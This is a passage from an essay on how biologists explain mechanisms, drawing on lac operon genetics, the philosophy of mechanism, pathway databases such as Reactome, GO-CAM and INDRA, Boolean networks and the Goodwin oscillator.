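| Present | Absent | Off | The repressor sits on the operator |
| Absent | Absent | Off | CAP can help, but the repressor sits on the operator |
| Present | Present | Barely on | Little lactose gets in, so the repressor mostly stays on the operator |
| Absent | Present | Fully on | The repressor has let go, and CAP helps RNA polymerase attach |

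The mechanism also implies what should happen when a part is broken. A cell should make β-galactosidase all the time if it has no working repressor, or if its operator has changed so that the repressor can't bind. To tell these two mutants apart, a researcher can add a second, normal copy of the operon and *lacI* on a separate piece of DNA. The repressor can drift through the cell, so one normal *lacI* gene should restore control over both copies of the operon. An operator affects only the genes beside it, so adding a normal one should not restore control over the genes next to the altered one.

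Jacob, Perrin and colleagues, in *The operon* (1960; English translation 2005), made this prediction about the operator. François Jacob, who shared the Nobel Prize with Monod, described the result in his 1965 lecture. In the excerpts in the Collège de France Newsletter's *Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2012), he recalls that the always-on mutants fell into two distinct groups with the predicted properties. The textbook page *Discovery of the lac System*, from Macmillan, describes how such tests work. Researchers grow the bacteria on glycerol, so that glucose doesn't interfere, with or without IPTG, a chemical that acts on the repressor as allolactose does. The table gives the pattern for β-galactosidase:

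| Cell | Without IPTG | With IPTG |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No enzyme | Enzyme |
| No working repressor | Enzyme | Enzyme |
| No working repressor, plus a normal *lacI* | No enzyme | Enzyme |
| Altered operator | Enzyme | Enzyme |
| Altered operator beside a working *lacZ*, plus a normal operator beside a broken *lacZ* | Enzyme | Enzyme |
| Altered operator beside a broken *lacZ*, plus a normal operator beside a working *lacZ* | No enzyme | Enzyme |

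The last two rows are the most informative. Both cells contain the same parts, and they behave differently only because of which operator is next to the working gene.

Another prediction is that a repressor that can bind the operator but not the inducer (allolactose or a substitute such as IPTG) should keep the operon off permanently, even in a cell that also has normal repressor. *Superrepressors of the lac Operon* discusses two mutants of this kind and calls them the crucial genetic argument that the repressor recognizes inducers directly.

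Biochemists then confirmed the account with isolated parts. In 1967 Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill showed that purified repressor binds to DNA containing the operator and releases it when inducer is present. More recently, *Broccoli aptamer allows quantitative transcription regulation studies in vitro* used the repressor to block transcription from a viral promoter outside cells. The block therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the bacterium, or even on the operon's own promoter.

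Mutations that arose by chance fit the account too. In *Adaptive Evolution of the Lactose Utilization Network in Experimentally Evolved Populations*, researchers sequenced bacteria that had evolved in the laboratory. Every always-on strain had a mutation in *lacI*, and in all but one the mutation added or removed the same four letters of DNA. Strains that had become easier to switch on had a single-letter change in the operator.

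### Sketches, schemas and possible mechanisms

When Jacob and Monod published their full model in 1961, they knew what the repressor did but not what it was made of, though they suspected RNA. Machamer and colleagues call an account like this a mechanism sketch, because it has gaps that nobody can yet fill. A mechanism schema also leaves out details, but those details are available. "A protein blocks a gene until a small molecule pulls it off" is now a schema that fits many bacterial genes. Filling in the *lac* repressor, its operator and allolactose turns it into a description of a particular mechanism.

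A very abstract schema does not always apply widely. Machamer and colleagues give the example of DNA → RNA → protein, which covers most protein synthesis in most species. The schema for some RNA viruses, RNA → protein, is no more detailed but applies to far fewer cases.

An explanation can also be complete without being true, because a description with no gaps may show only how something could work. Before the repressor hypothesis, Monod explained the always-on mutants by proposing that they made their own inducer. In 1959 Arthur Pardee, Jacob and Monod reported a test in which normal bacteria passed their *lacI* and *lacZ* genes to mutants that lacked working copies of both, with no lactose present. If the mutants had been making their own inducer, they should have gone on producing β-galactosidase. Production started within minutes but stopped after an hour or two, unless the researchers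 added inducer. By then the newly arrived *lacI* gene had produced enough repressor to shut *lacZ* down.

Another example is James Watson's 1954 proposal about how cells put the amino acids of a protein in the right order. He adapted an idea from the physicist George Gamow and suggested that RNA had holes of different shapes, and that each amino acid fell into the hole that fitted it. The proposal was plausible because it described parts and activities that could order the amino acids, and it agreed with evidence that RNA was involved. But most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and that RNA turned out to be very similar across species whose DNA differs greatly, so it was unlikely to have enough differently shaped holes to account for all their different proteins.

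Machamer and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make a phenomenon intelligible even if the explanation is incorrect. Darden, in *Discovering Mechanisms*, describes research as moving from how something could possibly work, to how it plausibly works, to how it actually works. A writer should say which of these stages an account has reached, because readers can't tell from how coherent it is.

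### Darden's three strategies for finding a mechanism

Darden (2002) draws three strategies from the history of biology in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*. She offers them as advice, without claiming that the scientists in her examples consciously followed them.

One way to write a mechanistic explanation is to fill in a known schema. In the abstract schema of natural selection, variants arise and some do better than others in their environment. Immunologists explain antibodies with the same schema, in which the body produces many different immune cells and those that recognize an invader multiply. The explanation of the *lac* operon also drew partly on a parallel case. At the Pasteur Institute in Paris, Jacob's laboratory studied viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria, while Monod's, at the other end of the corridor, studied β-galactosidase. According to *The Operon as a Conundrum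 of Gene Dynamics and Biochemical Constraints*, Jacob recalled that the two systems had seemed "mechanistically miles apart". The 1960 operon paper treats them together, with a repressor controlling the genes in both.

A familiar schema can also mislead. In the early 1950s, biochemists looked for the high-energy intermediates in protein synthesis, as they would for any reaction that needs energy. Their schema gave no role to DNA or RNA, so it couldn't explain the order of the amino acids.

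**Assembling known modules.** Biologists can build a possible mechanism from parts with a known job elsewhere. In 1970 researchers discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues used it to try to explain why *E. coli* seemed to produce more helpful mutations when it needed them. They proposed that a cell makes varied RNA copies of a gene, monitors which one works, and copies that one back into its DNA. Nobody found how the cell could do the monitoring, and later work showed that reverse transcriptase wasn't involved.

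**Chaining forwards or backwards.** If biologists know one stage of a mechanism, they can reason about what must come just before or after it. Watson and Francis Crick reasoned forwards from the paired bases of DNA to how a cell could copy it. Paul Zamecnik and Mahlon Hoagland worked backwards from a finished protein. Forming the strong bonds between its amino acids takes energy, so a high-energy compound had to come just before. They isolated one and found, to their surprise, that it was attached to RNA. Molecular biologists were meanwhile working forwards from DNA, and the two groups met in the middle.

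All three strategies produce possible mechanisms, and experiments then have to show which are real. Chaining is the most widely useful because it needs only one known stage. Readers can also use it to check a finished explanation, by asking whether each stage could lead to the next.

### How much detail to include

Philosophers disagree about what makes one correct description of a mechanism a better explanation than another. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists haven't said. She starts from the standard account of why a nerve cell releases neurotransmitter when neurotransmitter reaches it. Molecules bind to receptors, channels open, a change in voltage spreads along the cell, calcium enters at the far end and the cell releases its own neurotransmitter. She then constructs three bad explanations that also describe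 organized parts changing over time:

- One includes a slight vibration of the membrane that always follows binding but has no further effect. This mistakes a side effect for a cause.
- Another divides the cell into four equal chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The causes are real, but nobody would choose these parts.
- The last describes every atom in the cell.

Mechanists can rule out the vibration by borrowing Woodward's account of causes, since an intervention that stopped the vibration would not stop the release. Franklin-Hall considers this reasonable but says it adds nothing new about explanation. She finds the quarter-cells harder to exclude. Craver requires a good part to have stable properties, to exist under normal conditions, and to be something scientists can manipulate and detect in several ways. Franklin-Hall argues that a quarter of a neuron can meet all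 these requirements. She argues that it also passes Craver's test that changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part.

The atom-by-atom account also raises the problem of where to stop adding detail. Mechanists usually recommend describing parts one level below the phenomenon, but if describing a cell's parts improves an explanation, describing the parts of its molecules might improve it further.

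Craver and David Kaplan answer that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast being explained. The repressor's exact amino acid sequence hardly matters for explaining why *E. coli* makes β-galactosidase in lactose but not in glycerol. But a single changed amino acid in the repressor, at position 71, explains most of the difference between one of the always-on strains in the evolution experiment and a normal strain. Critics had taken mechanists to believe that more detail is always better, but Craver denies this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. The philosopher Lauren Ross finds his denial hard to reconcile with what he and Kaplan had published before.

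Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue that leaving out details can improve an explanation, because it reveals how the parts are organized. Suppose A switches on B, and C comes on only when both A and B are present. A short pulse of A ends before much B has built up, so C responds only to longer signals. This is true whatever molecules A, B and C are, and a full description of the molecules would make it harder to see.

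Michael Strevens gives a procedure for deciding what to leave out. He starts with a full causal account of an event, then removes details or makes them less specific as long as the account still guarantees the event. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference to whether the event happened. For example, the exact number of lactose molecules that entered a cell becomes "enough to free the operator".

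These answers give a writer good reason to leave out most of the atoms. They give less reason to avoid dividing a neuron into quarters, since what happens in a quarter does affect whether the neuron releases anything. Craver and Kaplan's contrasts help most here. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, silences nerve cells by blocking their sodium channels. Someone who has divided the cell into quarters can report that the first quarter failed to affect the next, but can't say what the poison changed. So the right parts depend on which questions the reader wants to answer. Franklin-Hall similarly says that levels depend partly on the behaviour we choose to explain.

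### When to write a pathway instead

Biologists often describe a system as a pathway, an ordered series of causal steps with most of the detail left out. Ross (2018), in *Causal Concepts in Biology*, argues that a pathway is a different kind of causal structure from a mechanism, with its own uses. A pathway traces the route of something that flows through a system, such as a sugar, a signal or blood, and shows that one step leads to another, but not how. Biologists find mechanisms by starting with one phenomenon and examining its parts in increasing detail. They often build pathway maps by tracing connections outwards, before they have any particular effect in mind, and can then use the same map to answer many questions.

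In one of her examples, from San Francisco Bay, some predatory fish contain high levels of selenium, which is toxic in large amounts, and others don't. The fish with high levels belong to a food chain that starts with clams, which contain a lot of selenium. The others belong to a chain that starts with crustaceans, which contain little. This explains the difference, and how each fish catches or digests its prey is irrelevant. But someone might then ask why clams contain so much more selenium than crustaceans. The field study behind Ross's example found that clams lose selenium about ten times more slowly, a process inside the animals that isn't on the map.

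Craver and Darden take a less favourable view of pathways, which they see as usually unfinished mechanisms. They warn against "chainology", in which researchers focus so much on the links of a chain that they lose sight of how the links work. Ross replies that biologists don't treat pathways as unfinished mechanisms. Biochemists say they have known the whole pathway of glycolysis, by which cells break down glucose, since the 1930s. Yet according to a textbook she quotes, it is doubtful that anyone has the complete mechanism of even one enzyme.

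Glennan (2025), in *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, replies that Ross conflates two meanings of "pathway". The word can mean a process, such as the breakdown of glucose, which counts as a mechanism on the minimal definition, or a lasting structure, such as a blood vessel, which doesn't. He thinks the important difference is between ways of describing causes, and that descriptions of pathways and of mechanisms can complement each other. The classification matters little to a writer, because Ross's examples show that a pathway can fully answer some questions, and Glennan can accept this.

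A pathway is usually the better explanation when the question is where something goes, what a blockage will affect, or why one place differs from another. A mechanism is better when the reader needs to know how a step happens or how to change it. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, calls for both. The body can't properly convert the amino acid phenylalanine into another one, tyrosine, so phenylalanine builds up and damages the brain. The pathway alone suggests the standard treatment, a diet low in phenylalanine with added tyrosine. Some patients can also take sapropterin, a synthetic form of a small molecule that the faulty enzyme needs to work. Coming up with that treatment required knowing how the enzyme carries out the step.

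## Putting the mechanism into a diagram, database entry or logical model

Sentences describe a mechanism one step at a time, but in many mechanisms several steps happen at once, or a later step affects an earlier one. This is one reason biologists usually draw mechanisms as well as describing them in words. Drawings can be as vague as sentences, so biologists have also developed standard formats for writing descriptions that a computer can search or run.

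### What a diagram adds

Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe that biologists often skim a paper's abstract and then go straight to the figures. They argue that diagrams are part of the explanation, not just illustrations of the text. A diagram can use position on the page to show where things are, and arrows to show the order of events. In a diagram of the heart, for example, a reader can immediately see that the two upper chambers pump together, and then the two lower ones do.

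Diagrams are especially useful for showing feedback. When cells break down glucose, they make pyruvate, which they turn into acetyl-CoA, the compound that feeds the Krebs cycle. If acetyl-CoA builds up faster than the cycle can use it, it inhibits the enzyme that makes pyruvate. A diagram can show this inhibition as an arrow running back to the earlier step. A sentence can contain the same information, but Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon argued in 1987 that a diagram makes the information easier to use, because it often puts the facts needed for the next inference close together.

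A diagram doesn't move, however, so the reader has to imagine the parts at work. Mary Hegarty timed people and tracked their eyes while they solved problems about pulleys. They worked out the movement of one pulley at a time, even though real pulleys move together, and they found it much harder to reason backwards through the system than forwards. When many parts affect one another, people lose track of some of the changes. A reader can therefore feel sure that a diagram explains a phenomenon even when the parts in it would not produce it.

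### Lazebnik's radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio, knowing only that it is a box that should play music. They would buy many working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see what happened. Eventually they would have a full list of the components, their connections and the effects of removing them. With this they could replace a burnt-out component. But it probably wouldn't help if several components were badly tuned, because a badly tuned component looks the same as a good one and has the same connections.

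Lazebnik, who studied how cells kill themselves, thought an engineer could repair the radio and a biologist couldn't because engineers have a more precise language. In his caricature, biologists put their favourite protein in the middle of a diagram and join it to everything else with two-way arrows. He thought their sentences were vague too, such as the claim that a balance between two kinds of protein "appears to control the cell viability". This is hard to refute with any result, because it doesn't specify what balance would keep a cell alive. In a circuit diagram, by contrast, each symbol has a fixed meaning, and the key components have numbers attached.

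The fixed meanings let every engineer read the diagram the same way, and the numbers let them calculate what the circuit will do. Biologists now have several notations with fixed meanings, but most of these don't include the numbers. Biologists also need to know what to draw. Lazebnik says his radio stayed broken partly because he had lost its circuit diagram, and nobody has ever had a complete diagram of a cell.

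### One signalling step in several formats

MEK1 and ERK2 are kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. They belong to a chain of proteins that helps control when cells divide. MEK1 activates ERK2 by attaching phosphates to it, which biologists normally write as "MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2".

The table below shows how several formats can express this step. The Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN) is a drawing standard, and Reactome is a free database of reactions in human cells. A GO-CAM, or Gene Ontology Causal Activity Model, links what one gene's product does to what another's does. INDRA is software that collects claims about molecules and builds models from them. *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly* (Gyori, Bachman and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. T185 means the amino acid threonine at position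 185 in the protein. S stands for serine and Y for tyrosine.

| Format | The step | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | MEK1 activity → ERK2 activity | Can changing MEK1 change ERK2? |
| SBGN Process Description | ERK2 and ATP become phosphorylated ERK2 and ADP, with active MEK1 as the catalyst | What goes into the step, and what comes out? |
| Reactome | The same reaction, with phosphates at T185 and Y187, the place in the cell and references | What is the evidence, and which reactions come next? |
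| GO-CAM | MEK1's "MAP kinase kinase activity" directly positively regulates ERK2's "MAP kinase activity", in the cytosol | What does each gene's product do, and how does it affect the next one? |
| INDRA Statement | Phosphorylation; enzyme MEK1 with phosphates at S218 and S222; substrate ERK2; site T185 | What exactly did a source report? |
| Rule | Active MEK1 adds a phosphate to any ERK2 that lacks one at T185, at rate k | How do the amounts change over time, given the rates? |
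| Boolean network | ERK2 is on at the next step if MEK1 is on now | Which patterns of on and off can the system settle into? |

SBGN has three languages. Process Description follows molecules as they change, which makes it precise but crowded. Activity Flow shows only which activities increase or decrease which others, so it is close to a causal graph with a plus or minus on each arrow. Entity Relationship shows each relationship independently of the others, so *Promoting Coordinated Development of Community-Based Information Standards for Modeling in Biology* recommends it for proteins that can combine in too many ways for anyone to draw every combination.

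A causal graph doesn't show how causes combine. If a gene has two activators, the graph has the same two arrows whether either activator is enough or the gene needs both. A Boolean network has to specify which it is, with OR or AND.

Two people using the same standard format can still record the same reaction differently. Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023), in *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale*, found at least eight versions of the MEK1 step in Pathway Commons, a collection that combines many databases. Some versions gave MEK1 no phosphates, while others gave it two or three. Only some specified where the phosphates go on ERK2, and one included ATP. Most of these differences are in the level of detail, so the versions could all be true. But a program that counted each version as a separate reaction would get eight reactions instead of one.

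### How Reactome and GO-CAM curators work

*Eight quick tips for using the reactome knowledgebase* (Li, Milacic and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Reactome contained 16,423 reactions involving 11,694 human proteins. That is about 57% of the estimated 20,533 human proteins. The reactions form chains, because the output of one can be the input of another. For instance, one reaction cuts the growth factor EGF free from the cell membrane, and in another the free EGF binds its receptor.

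Reactome's curators update it every quarter and try to record what experts currently agree on, rather than everything published. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025) explains that curators choose a small set of authoritative papers, use at least two independent sources where they can, and have outside experts review the result. AI tools help them find relevant papers, but people do the reviewing. When the team searched its 39,806 references for retracted papers, it found 62. It then reviewed 90 affected reactions, revised 66 and removed 18. These numbers are small, but the search could catch only errors that had led to a retraction.

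Reactome also marks gaps, using what it calls "black box" reactions. An "unknown" black box marks a step that biologists know occurs but haven't worked out, such as an unidentified enzyme activating a protein by cutting it. An "omitted" black box marks a step that Reactome describes in full elsewhere, such as the copying of a gene into RNA. This distinction is close to the one between a mechanism sketch and a mechanism schema, and readers can tell from the label whether looking further would help.

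GO-CAMs are usually simpler, because they link activities and leave out many of the molecules that bind and separate along the way. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,571 expert-curated models in July 2025, nearly five times as many as three years earlier. Of these, 907 are for human genes. Trained curators build the models and attach evidence to each element.

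Curators of PomBase, a database for fission yeast, have joined their GO-CAMs into one large model, which revealed problems that were hard to see in the separate models. In some places, biologists know that a reaction happens but not which protein carries it out. In others, a pathway seems to be essential and to have no alternative route, yet the yeast survives without one of the pathway's genes. Lazebnik had predicted that formal descriptions would expose missing links, though he expected comparisons of measured and calculated values to reveal them.

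This kind of curation is slow. Bachman and colleagues cite an estimate that Pathway Commons covers only 1–3% of the available literature. It may cover a larger share of known mechanisms, since many papers report the same ones, but a lot is still missing. They used INDRA to look for the missing mechanisms, running six text-reading programs on 567,507 articles and adding the contents of existing databases. This produced about 900,000 distinct interactions among human proteins. The programs made more mistakes than human curators do, so INDRA gives each interaction a "belief score" based partly on how many of the programs found it. The score estimates whether the programs read the articles correctly, so an interaction can have a high score even if the articles that report it are wrong.

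### From sentences to a model that runs

An INDRA Statement contains only what its source reported, a principle that Gyori and colleagues call "don't know, don't write". The Statement in the table, for instance, doesn't specify whether phosphates at S218 and S222 are enough to activate MEK1. A model has to specify this before a computer can run it. When INDRA builds a model, it ignores anything the Statement doesn't mention, so by default the two phosphates are enough. A detail that nobody has studied therefore makes no difference in the model, and the user has to judge whether that is reasonable.

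The user also has to choose how to represent the step. In the simplest version, MEK1 modifies ERK2 in one go, at a rate proportional to the amounts of both, with one unknown constant. The Michaelis-Menten equation has two. A version in which MEK1 first binds ERK2 and then releases it has three, and one that also includes ATP binding has five. Only the version with ATP can represent a drug that competes with ATP to bind the enzyme. But the more constants a model has, the harder they are to estimate from data.

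INDRA writes such models as rules, which keeps them short. A protein with ten sites that can each carry a phosphate has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and an ordinary set of equations would have to track each one separately. A rule for adding a phosphate to one site leaves out the other nine, so it covers 512 states at once. Listing every possible complex in the signalling that EGF sets off in cells would take more than 10¹⁹ entries.

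Gyori and colleagues tested INDRA on a diagram from a review by Jeremy Purvis and Galit Lahav. The diagram concerns p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage. When both strands of the DNA break, the level of active p53 rises and falls in pulses, but when only one strand breaks, it stays high. According to the review, this is because a protein called Wip1 switches off ATM, the kinase that responds to double-strand breaks, but not ATR, the related kinase that responds to single-strand breaks.

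The researchers wrote a sentence for each arrow and used INDRA to build and run the model, but p53 didn't pulse. They noticed that nothing in the diagram switched off Wip1 or Mdm2, another protein in the loop, so they added sentences for this. The model still produced no pulses, because the loop had no delay. Finally, they added the known fact that active ATM activates more ATM, and this made p53 pulse.

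Small differences in wording also changed the model's behavior. In a more detailed version, "Active ATM phosphorylates another ATM molecule" gave pulses, but "ATM phosphorylates itself" gave none at any of the settings tested. INDRA translated the second sentence into a reaction in which each molecule modifies only itself, so active molecules couldn't activate others.

Purvis and Lahav knew about the missing inhibition, since their group had included it in earlier equations, and they probably left it out to keep the diagram clear. The diagram showed which feedback differs between the two kinds of damage, but a reader who tried to imagine how the system changes over time could easily have believed that it also explained the pulses. The repaired model shows that the added steps are enough to produce pulses, though cells may produce them differently. The group's earlier equations instead built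 the delay in directly.

### A Boolean network worked by hand

A Boolean network can show what a feedback loop might do without rate constants. Each part is either on (1) or off (0), and a logical rule gives its next state from the current state of whatever acts on it. *The status of causality in biological databases* (Touré, Flobak and colleagues, 2020) recommends such models for large networks and for cases where biologists know little about the reactions.

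Suppose that A switches on B, B switches on C, and C switches off A. The chain that contains MEK1 has roughly this shape. A kinase called RAF activates MEK, MEK activates ERK, and ERK inhibits proteins that help to activate RAF. The rules are:

next A = NOT C

next B = A

next C = B

Three parts that can each be on or off have eight possible states. If all the parts update together, each state leads to exactly one other:

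| A B C now | A B C next |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 |

Take the second row. C is off, so A stays on. A is on, so B comes on. B was off, so C stays off, and the result is 110. Following the rows from one to the next gives a cycle of six states and a cycle of two:

000 → 100 → 110 → 111 → 011 → 001 → 000

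010 → 101 → 010

In the longer cycle, A, B and C turn on one after another, then turn off in the same order. The system never comes to rest, because a resting state would need B to equal A, C to equal B, and A to be the opposite of C, which is impossible.

The cycle of two depends on all three parts switching at exactly the same moment, which is unlikely in a cell. A modeller can check how much this matters by letting only one part change at a time, which is called asynchronous updating. From 010, the next state is then 110, 000 or 011, depending on which part changes first. From 101, it is 001, 111 or 100. All six states belong to the longer cycle, so the cycle of two disappears. The longer cycle survives because only one part is due to change in each of its states.

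The network also predicts the results of interventions. Deleting C would leave A permanently on, so B would come on too and the system would stop at 110. If we changed the last rule of the loop so that C switched A on (next A = C), the system could rest with all three off or all three on.

The behaviour therefore depends on whether one arrow means "switches on" or "switches off", and databases don't always record this. When Touré and colleagues downloaded SignaLink, a database of signalling interactions, in September 2020, about 74,000 of its 89,000 interactions had an unknown effect. A modeller could use these to see which proteins are connected, but to work out what a loop does, they would have to guess whether each one switches its target on or off.

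### What is lost in translation

Someone who wants to know what a cell will do might take the MEK1 step from Reactome, turn it into a causal graph, and then turn the graph into a Boolean network. Some information about amounts and timing is missing before the first conversion. Reactome's entry *MAP2K1 phosphorylates MAPK3*, which covers the same step for a close relative of ERK2, shows that the reaction uses two molecules of ATP, but not how much MEK1 a cell contains or how fast the reaction goes.

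Reactome records a protein's location and gives each modified form its own entry. For example, Reactome's *p-S218,S222,T286,T292-MAP2K1 [cytosol]* is MEK1 with phosphates at four sites, in the fluid part of the cell. A causal graph usually reduces all the forms of MEK1 to a single node. It also leaves out the ATP and the places where the phosphates attach, so a researcher trying to block the step by changing one amino acid in ERK2 couldn't tell from the graph which one to change. *Translation of SBGN maps* describes Activity Flow maps as more abstract than Process Description maps and often ambiguous.

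Converting the graph to a Boolean network replaces amounts with on and off, and time with numbered steps. The network can't directly represent a drug that blocks half of a cell's MEK1, because the modeller has to count MEK1 as either working or not. The steps don't correspond to minutes or hours. The three-part ring always oscillates in its Boolean form, but it may settle to a steady level when modelled with rates.

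A modeller can restore some of this detail by adding nodes, such as separate ones for ERK2 in the cytosol and in the nucleus. But software can't recover a phosphate site or a location from a plain arrow, so it is safer to write the most detailed version first and derive the simpler ones from it.

Cell type is the easiest of these lost details to overlook. GO-CAMs can include it, as *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* explains, and so can Reactome entries, but a plain causal graph has no place for it. If one arrow comes from an experiment on liver cells and the next from one on neurons, the graph shows a route that may not exist in any cell. Reactome, GO-CAM and INDRA all keep references to the evidence, so a reader can check which cells the experiments used before relying on the whole route.

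## Deciding when the mechanism also needs equations

An arrow diagram doesn't contain the numbers that determine whether a loop like the three-part Boolean ring keeps oscillating in a real cell or settles at a steady level.

### One diagram, several behaviours

In 1965 the biologist Brian Goodwin published a model of a gene that represses itself in three steps, based on the work on the *lac* operon. The gene produces messenger RNA (X), the RNA produces an enzyme (Y), and the enzyme produces a repressor (Z) that blocks the gene:

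X → Y → Z ⊣ X

It is easy to imagine this loop producing a rhythm. The repressor builds up and blocks the gene, all three molecules run down, and the gene comes back on. But each swing could also be smaller than the last, until production and decay balance. To find out which will happen, we need equations:

dX/dt = a / (1 + (Z/K)ⁿ) − b·X

dY/dt = c·X − b·Y

dZ/dt = d·Y − b·Z

Each line gives production minus decay. The constants a, c and d set how fast the cell makes each molecule, and b is the decay rate, which for now is the same for all three. K is the amount of repressor that halves the gene's output.

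The Hill coefficient n, which set the steepness of haemoglobin's curve, here sets how sharply output falls as the repressor increases. Cutting output from 90% to 10% of its maximum takes an 81-fold rise in repressor if n is 1, but only a 1.7-fold rise if n is 8. Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé (2013) point out in *The Goodwin Model* that the number of binding sites is only an upper limit on n, though biologists often read n as the number of molecules that bind together. Haemoglobin, for instance, has four sites and an n of 2.8.

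We can find the value of n needed for a lasting rhythm by following a small ripple around the loop. Suppose the three amounts rise and fall slightly around their balance point. This ripple will keep going only if it returns to its starting point in step with itself and no smaller than before.

1. Repression turns peaks into troughs, which shifts the ripple by half a cycle. The three molecules have to supply the other half, so each must delay the ripple by a sixth of a cycle, or 60 degrees.
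2. Each molecule also shrinks the ripple, because an amount that builds up and decays gradually smooths out changes in supply. With a constant decay rate, a delay of θ multiplies the ripple's relative size by cos θ. Since cos 60° is ½, the three molecules together shrink it to (½)³, or one eighth.
3. Repression therefore has to magnify the ripple eightfold, so that a 1% rise in repressor cuts the gene's output by 8%. In the first equation, a 1% rise cuts output by n × r per cent, where r is the fraction of the maximum output that the repressor is already blocking. Since r is always less than 1, n must be greater than 8.

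The same reasoning gives a threshold of 1/cosᴸ(180°/L) for a loop of L steps. With four steps it is 4. With two steps, each molecule would have to delay the ripple by 90 degrees, which would shrink it to nothing, so a two-step loop of this kind can never keep up a rhythm. In *On the functional diversity of dynamical behaviour in genetic and metabolic feedback*, Nguyen and Kulasiri (2009) reach the same thresholds with a standard stability test and show that the threshold is lowest when all the molecules decay at the same rate. In a three-step loop, if one molecule decays ten times as fast as the other two, n has to exceed about 24.

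All the cases in this table have the same arrow diagram:

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| n = 2 | The swings die out |
| n = 10, equal decay rates, output at balance below 20% of its maximum | The rhythm continues |
| n = 10, equal decay rates, output at balance above 20% of its maximum | The swings die out |
| n = 10, one molecule decaying ten times as fast as the others | The swings die out |

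Goodwin himself solved his equations on an analog computer and wrongly reported lasting oscillations at much lower values of n. J. S. Griffith showed in 1968 that n had to be greater than 8, and *The Goodwin Oscillator and its Legacy* (Gonze and Ruoff, 2020) attributes Goodwin's result to numerical errors. A simulation can therefore mislead too, and it tests only the values someone has tried, whereas the derivation covers them all.

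Gonze and Ruoff add that the usual ways repressors bind rarely give an n above 3 or 4. Cells could still have such rhythms, because the threshold of 8 applies only if repression is the loop's only source of steepness. For example, if the enzymes that break the molecules down can become saturated, the loop can oscillate even with an n of 1. *Feedback Loops of the Mammalian Circadian Clock Constitute Repressilator* describes a loop of three repressions in a row that needs an n of only about 2. So if a simple loop in a cell oscillates, the diagram probably leaves out part of the mechanism.

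### Dynamic mechanistic explanation

Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, recommend combining the two kinds of description in what they call dynamic mechanistic explanation. Biologists first take a mechanism apart to identify its parts and what they do. They then represent the whole mechanism with a set of equations whose variables and terms stand for those parts and operations. Solving the equations shows what the mechanism, as described, would do over time.

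Their main example is circadian rhythms, the roughly 24-hour cycles that continue even when an organism has no cues to the time of day. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer reported fruit flies with short cycles, long cycles or none, and traced all three defects to one gene, *period*. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash found that the gene's messenger RNA rises and falls daily, and that its protein, PER, follows about eight hours later. They proposed that PER enters the nucleus and blocks its own gene.

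Bechtel and Abrahamsen trace this loop in words and arrive at a plausible 24-hour cycle. But they point out that many systems oscillate at first and then stop oscillating, and that nobody can tell whether this one will by imagining the steps.

Albert Goldbeter answered the question in 1995 with five equations that covered the RNA and PER, including PER's phosphorylation and its movement into the nucleus. With some values for the constants, the levels soon stopped changing, but with others, which he argued were biologically realistic, the system produced a lasting 24-hour rhythm and returned to the same cycle from different starting amounts. Changing only the maximum rate at which PER breaks down could produce periods from 19.3 to 64 hours. This suggested how different mutations in one gene could make some flies' clocks run fast and others' slow.

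But the mechanism in the model was partly wrong. PER turned out to lack the region it would need to bind DNA, so it can't block its gene directly. Biologists later found other proteins that complete the loop. In mammals, for example, PER and a partner called CRY remove a pair of activating proteins from the DNA. Goldbeter had shown that a loop like this could keep time, but his equations couldn't show whether PER acted on the gene by itself.

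Equations can also reveal that a mechanism has a step missing. *Network switches and their role in circadian clocks* (del Olmo, Legewie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the delay in such a loop has to be about a quarter of its period, or about six hours for a daily clock. For most genes, making RNA and then protein takes minutes to hours, so something else must slow the loop down. In flies, the likely cause is PER's slow entry into the nucleus, which takes about five and a half hours. In mammals, it may be the gradual addition of phosphates to PER2, a version of PER.

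A modeller also has to check what each term in the equations stands in for. Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé replaced the Hill term in Goodwin's model with an explicit series of reactions. In their version, a protein switches the gene on, and Z is an enzyme that adds phosphates to that protein. The protein stops working only when all its phosphate sites are full. The detailed model behaved almost exactly like Goodwin's when these reactions were fast, but the rhythm disappeared when they were 10,000 times slower. The Hill term is therefore a fair summary only if the reactions it represents are much faster than the rest of the loop.

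On Bechtel and Abrahamsen's account, the equations show what the described parts will do. Brigandt (2013), in *Systems Biology and the Integration of Mechanistic Explanation and Mathematical Explanation*, goes further and argues that the equations can be part of what explains the phenomenon. He has in mind phenomena that are not quantities, such as robustness, a system's ability to keep working when disturbed. A question can need equations even if its answer isn't a number. Whether Goodwin's loop oscillates is a yes-or-no question, but someone who knew every part and arrow still couldn't answer it, because the answer depends on how steep the repression is. An explanation that leaves out the steepness is therefore incomplete.

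Brigandt, in *Explanation of Molecular Processes without Tracking Mechanism Operation*, adds that we can sometimes understand a system without following its operation from moment to moment. For example, the argument about the ripple shows that every two-step loop must settle, which no simulation of a particular loop could show.

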